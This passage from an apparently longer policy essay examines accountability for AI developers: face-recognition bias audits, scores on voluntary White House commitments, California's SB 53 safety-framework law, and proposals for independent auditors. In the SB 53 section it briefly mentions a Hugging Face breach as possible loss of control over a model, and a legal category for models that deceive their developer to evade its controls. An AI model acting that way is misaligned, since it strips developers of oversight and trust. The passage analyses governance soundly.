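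The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested them in 2017. Their overall error rates in 2018 were 8.7% and 6.6%, within the range of the named companies a year earlier (6.2% to 12.1%). Amazon and Kairos may have been improving just as fast from a worse start, or not improving at all. Buolamwini and Raji also selected the companies deliberately, choosing Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so it had been under some of the same pressure.

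It is also hard to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of learning the findings. The companies had the findings for about seven weeks before being named in the press, and IBM had updated results ready when the study came out. IBM must have started its repair before the public knew of the problem, although it knew publication was coming.

The headline numbers make the repair look broader than it was. On its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17% in the follow-up. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. A later US government study of 189 face-recognition algorithms examined a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones,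 depending on the algorithm. *Two-Face* (2021), another audit of such systems, notes that several follow-up studies still found disparities after the first audit.

Fixing the bias also cut the products' overall error by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and no company had to give up a launch. Even the developer in the worked example would make a repair that required so little sacrifice. The companies gave up more in June 2020, when IBM left the face-recognition market and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to the police, at least for a time. These decisions followed mass protests for racial equality and were not a direct response to a new test. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but the protests probably decided the timing.

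No comparable study of dangerous capabilities seems to exist, and one would be difficult to run because developers replace their models so quickly. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes 13 months of tests, with 248,400 queries, for bias in how language models judge startup pitches. During that time, providers retired two of the models, removed a third and changed a fourth without changing its name. The bias persisted, and the successors showed it in different forms. The study did not compare named companies with unnamed ones, so it doesn't show that publicity fails. But a researcher repeating Buolamwini and Raji's method would often find that the original product no longer existed.

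### Scoring companies on what they publish

A league table is another form of publicity. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as red teaming, security and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show that it had done what the indicator described.

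The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was about 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9%, but their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. A company has good reasons not to explain in detail how it guards its most valuable files, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got its point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang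 and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The commitments were so vague that two researchers scoring them separately agreed on only 76% of the 480 scores before discussing the rest. More seriously, none of the indicators measures whether an evaluation's findings changed a company's decision. The closest covers whether a company reports on the adversarial testing it used to judge that a model was fit to release. A company that published such a report and ignored its findings would score as well as one that cancelled the launch because of them.

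The scores also cannot show whether the commitments had any effect. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but the first group included most of the leading developers, which may already have been doing more. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making such commitments, what they did about each one, and especially what they did that they would not have done otherwise.

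League tables may still work indirectly. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen (2024) of an older index that ranks technology companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaign groups and found that the index gave campaigners information they could use. This is some reason to publish scores, but it doesn't show that the companies changed their behaviour.

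### California makes the framework binding

The 2023 commitments carried no penalty. California went further with SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the developer's thresholds and safeguards, how it uses outside evaluators, and what would lead it to revise the framework.

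The developer chooses most of what goes into its framework, and the law then requires it to follow that framework. If it breaks the framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

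SB 53 also requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Google DeepMind softened its framework in 2025 with no clear justification. A developer covered by the law can still soften its framework, but it must now give a reason.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. In the worked example, the developer gained 30 units by breaking its promise and launching a model worth 100, so a fine would have to exceed 30% of the launch's value to deter it. A fine of $1 million would deter only launches worth less than about $3.3 million. If the state caught one violation in ten, the fine would need to be ten times as large to have the same effect. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. In practice, a developer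 that lost a case would also lose customers and face lawsuits and bad publicity, and Anthropic, which now has public shareholders, might see its share price fall. These losses could easily exceed the fine.

There seems to have been no public enforcement case under SB 53 by the end of November 2026. The best-known allegation is the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes. The lack of cases is hard to interpret because the law is less than a year old and an investigation could be under way in private. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said in February that it was too soon to judge its effect (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

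The law's incident rules are also narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Legislators limited several categories to incidents that caused actual harm. On a plain reading, the breach of Hugging Face probably did not qualify as loss of control. It is debatable whether the breach fell under a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

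### Anthropic's second framework

The main objection to SB 53 is that it makes specific promises legally riskier than vague ones, because the state can fine a developer only for breaking a clear promise.

Anthropic was an early test of SB 53. It had endorsed the bill and already had the most detailed safety policy in the industry, the Responsible Scaling Policy. But just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, and two months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

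There is a fair case for keeping the safety policy separate from the legal document. If a company could be fined for missing any goal in its safety policy, its lawyers would remove the ambitious ones, and everyone would lose a useful statement of its aims. With two documents, Anthropic can set itself hard goals and report when it misses them. This helps people who want to understand the company, but it does much less for those who wanted the law to enforce the promises that had earned Anthropic their trust.

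The law may still apply to the voluntary policy in some ways. SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic could therefore violate it by claiming to follow its policy when it did not. The law's definition of a framework (documented protocols to assess and reduce catastrophic risks) also seems to describe the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a court might have to decide whether a developer can choose which of its documents counts as its framework.

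Legislators could respond by writing minimum standards. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks the open-ended approach is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to specify the best safeguards. Gallagher agrees with him about lawmakers but doesn't think companies should therefore write their own rules. She points to financial reporting, where an expert non-profit writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar arrangement seems better for AI, though accountants had decades of experience to draw on, while AI evaluators still disagree about what many of their tests measure.

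### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and comply with them, so it is open to the same objection. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), bills under consideration in New York and Illinois in 2025 would also have required annual third-party audits. The report, which California's governor had requested, recommended an approach of "trust but verify". SB 53 does more to require disclosure than to verify it. The governor had vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which contained a section on audits, and Wiener left audits out of SB 53.

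The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a commitment to reassess a model under set conditions. A company that signs it agrees to update its risk report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Those grounds could include a serious incident or a material change in the model's abilities. For its most capable models, the company must also normally update the report at least every six months. Few of the developers' own frameworks combine a trigger with a date in this way. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, though, so the public may not find out whether a company updated it in time.

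State laws may not last in their present form. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state laws on AI and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them.

### What an audit would add

A regulator can punish a developer for breaking a safety promise only if it learns that the promise was broken. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 with authors at more than 20 organisations, proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, reading records of how it makes safety decisions and interviewing its staff. Outsiders would need those records to tell whether an evaluation's findings changed a launch.

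The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the proposal calls for leading developers to reach soon, auditors have more confidential access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. The proposal also calls for an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, and for new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. The expiry rule would deal with the problem that *Auditing a Moving Target* describes.

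Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain from more demand for outside evaluation. They may still be right, and they know better than most how little access evaluators get. But the argument for audits rests mainly on experience in other industries, and no study has yet compared AI developers with and without auditors. Gallagher also objects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied. Under the proposal, auditors would judge companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies, which partly answers this objection.

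In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match this. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to carry out its commitment. On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

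OpenAI's November agreements with four outside evaluators are the most concrete public step since then, but they are too recent to have shown any effect on a release. The accord is voluntary and lets companies choose how to meet it, a weakness Wang and colleagues also found in the 2023 commitments.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two California laws from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law will have to register and meet rules on independence. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, but if someone sues over harm from a model, a court may consider the fact that the developer had one. This gives developers a reason to commission audits, possibly just for legal protection. It could also make findings harder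 to ignore, because each report must list the deficiencies and how to fix them, and a plaintiff could use the report as evidence that the developer left known problems alone.

### Who pays, who publishes and who can stop a launch

Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, so a harsh evaluation could hurt a partner that Accenture profits from. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it still has reasons to stay on good terms with them. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. It also suggests modelling an "auditor of auditors" on the US body that oversees accounting firms and giving it the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

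Developers usually control the scope of evaluations as well. OpenAI restricted what METR could recommend about gpt-oss, and SecureBio had to narrow its assessment of Astra for lack of time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. No such mandate existed when NPR published its report in the autumn. The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but does not require it.

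*Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes a register of audit results, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved readers. This would prevent companies from hiding a bad result behind a nondisclosure agreement or softening it in a review before publication. California's registry will list auditors rather than audit results. Mondaq reports that auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, but mentions no duty to publish them.

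None of these laws or pledges allows an auditor to stop a release. Financial auditors can't close a company either, but they can refuse to approve its accounts, which matters because investors and lenders rely on that approval. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends building similar pressure through insurance and government purchasing. In the worked example, a developer would no longer gain from launching a flagged model if it stood to lose more than 30 units' worth of insurance or contracts by doing so. Auditors would not need a veto, as long as insurers and governments took the audits seriously.

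An auditor with a full veto would take the blame for a disaster but gain nothing from a useful product, so it might block too many launches on weak evidence. Developers would also look for the most lenient auditor. A power to delay might be a better compromise. If an auditor could hold up a launch for two weeks after a serious finding while the board answered it in writing, the company would keep the final decision, but someone with authority would have to read the report before the launch.
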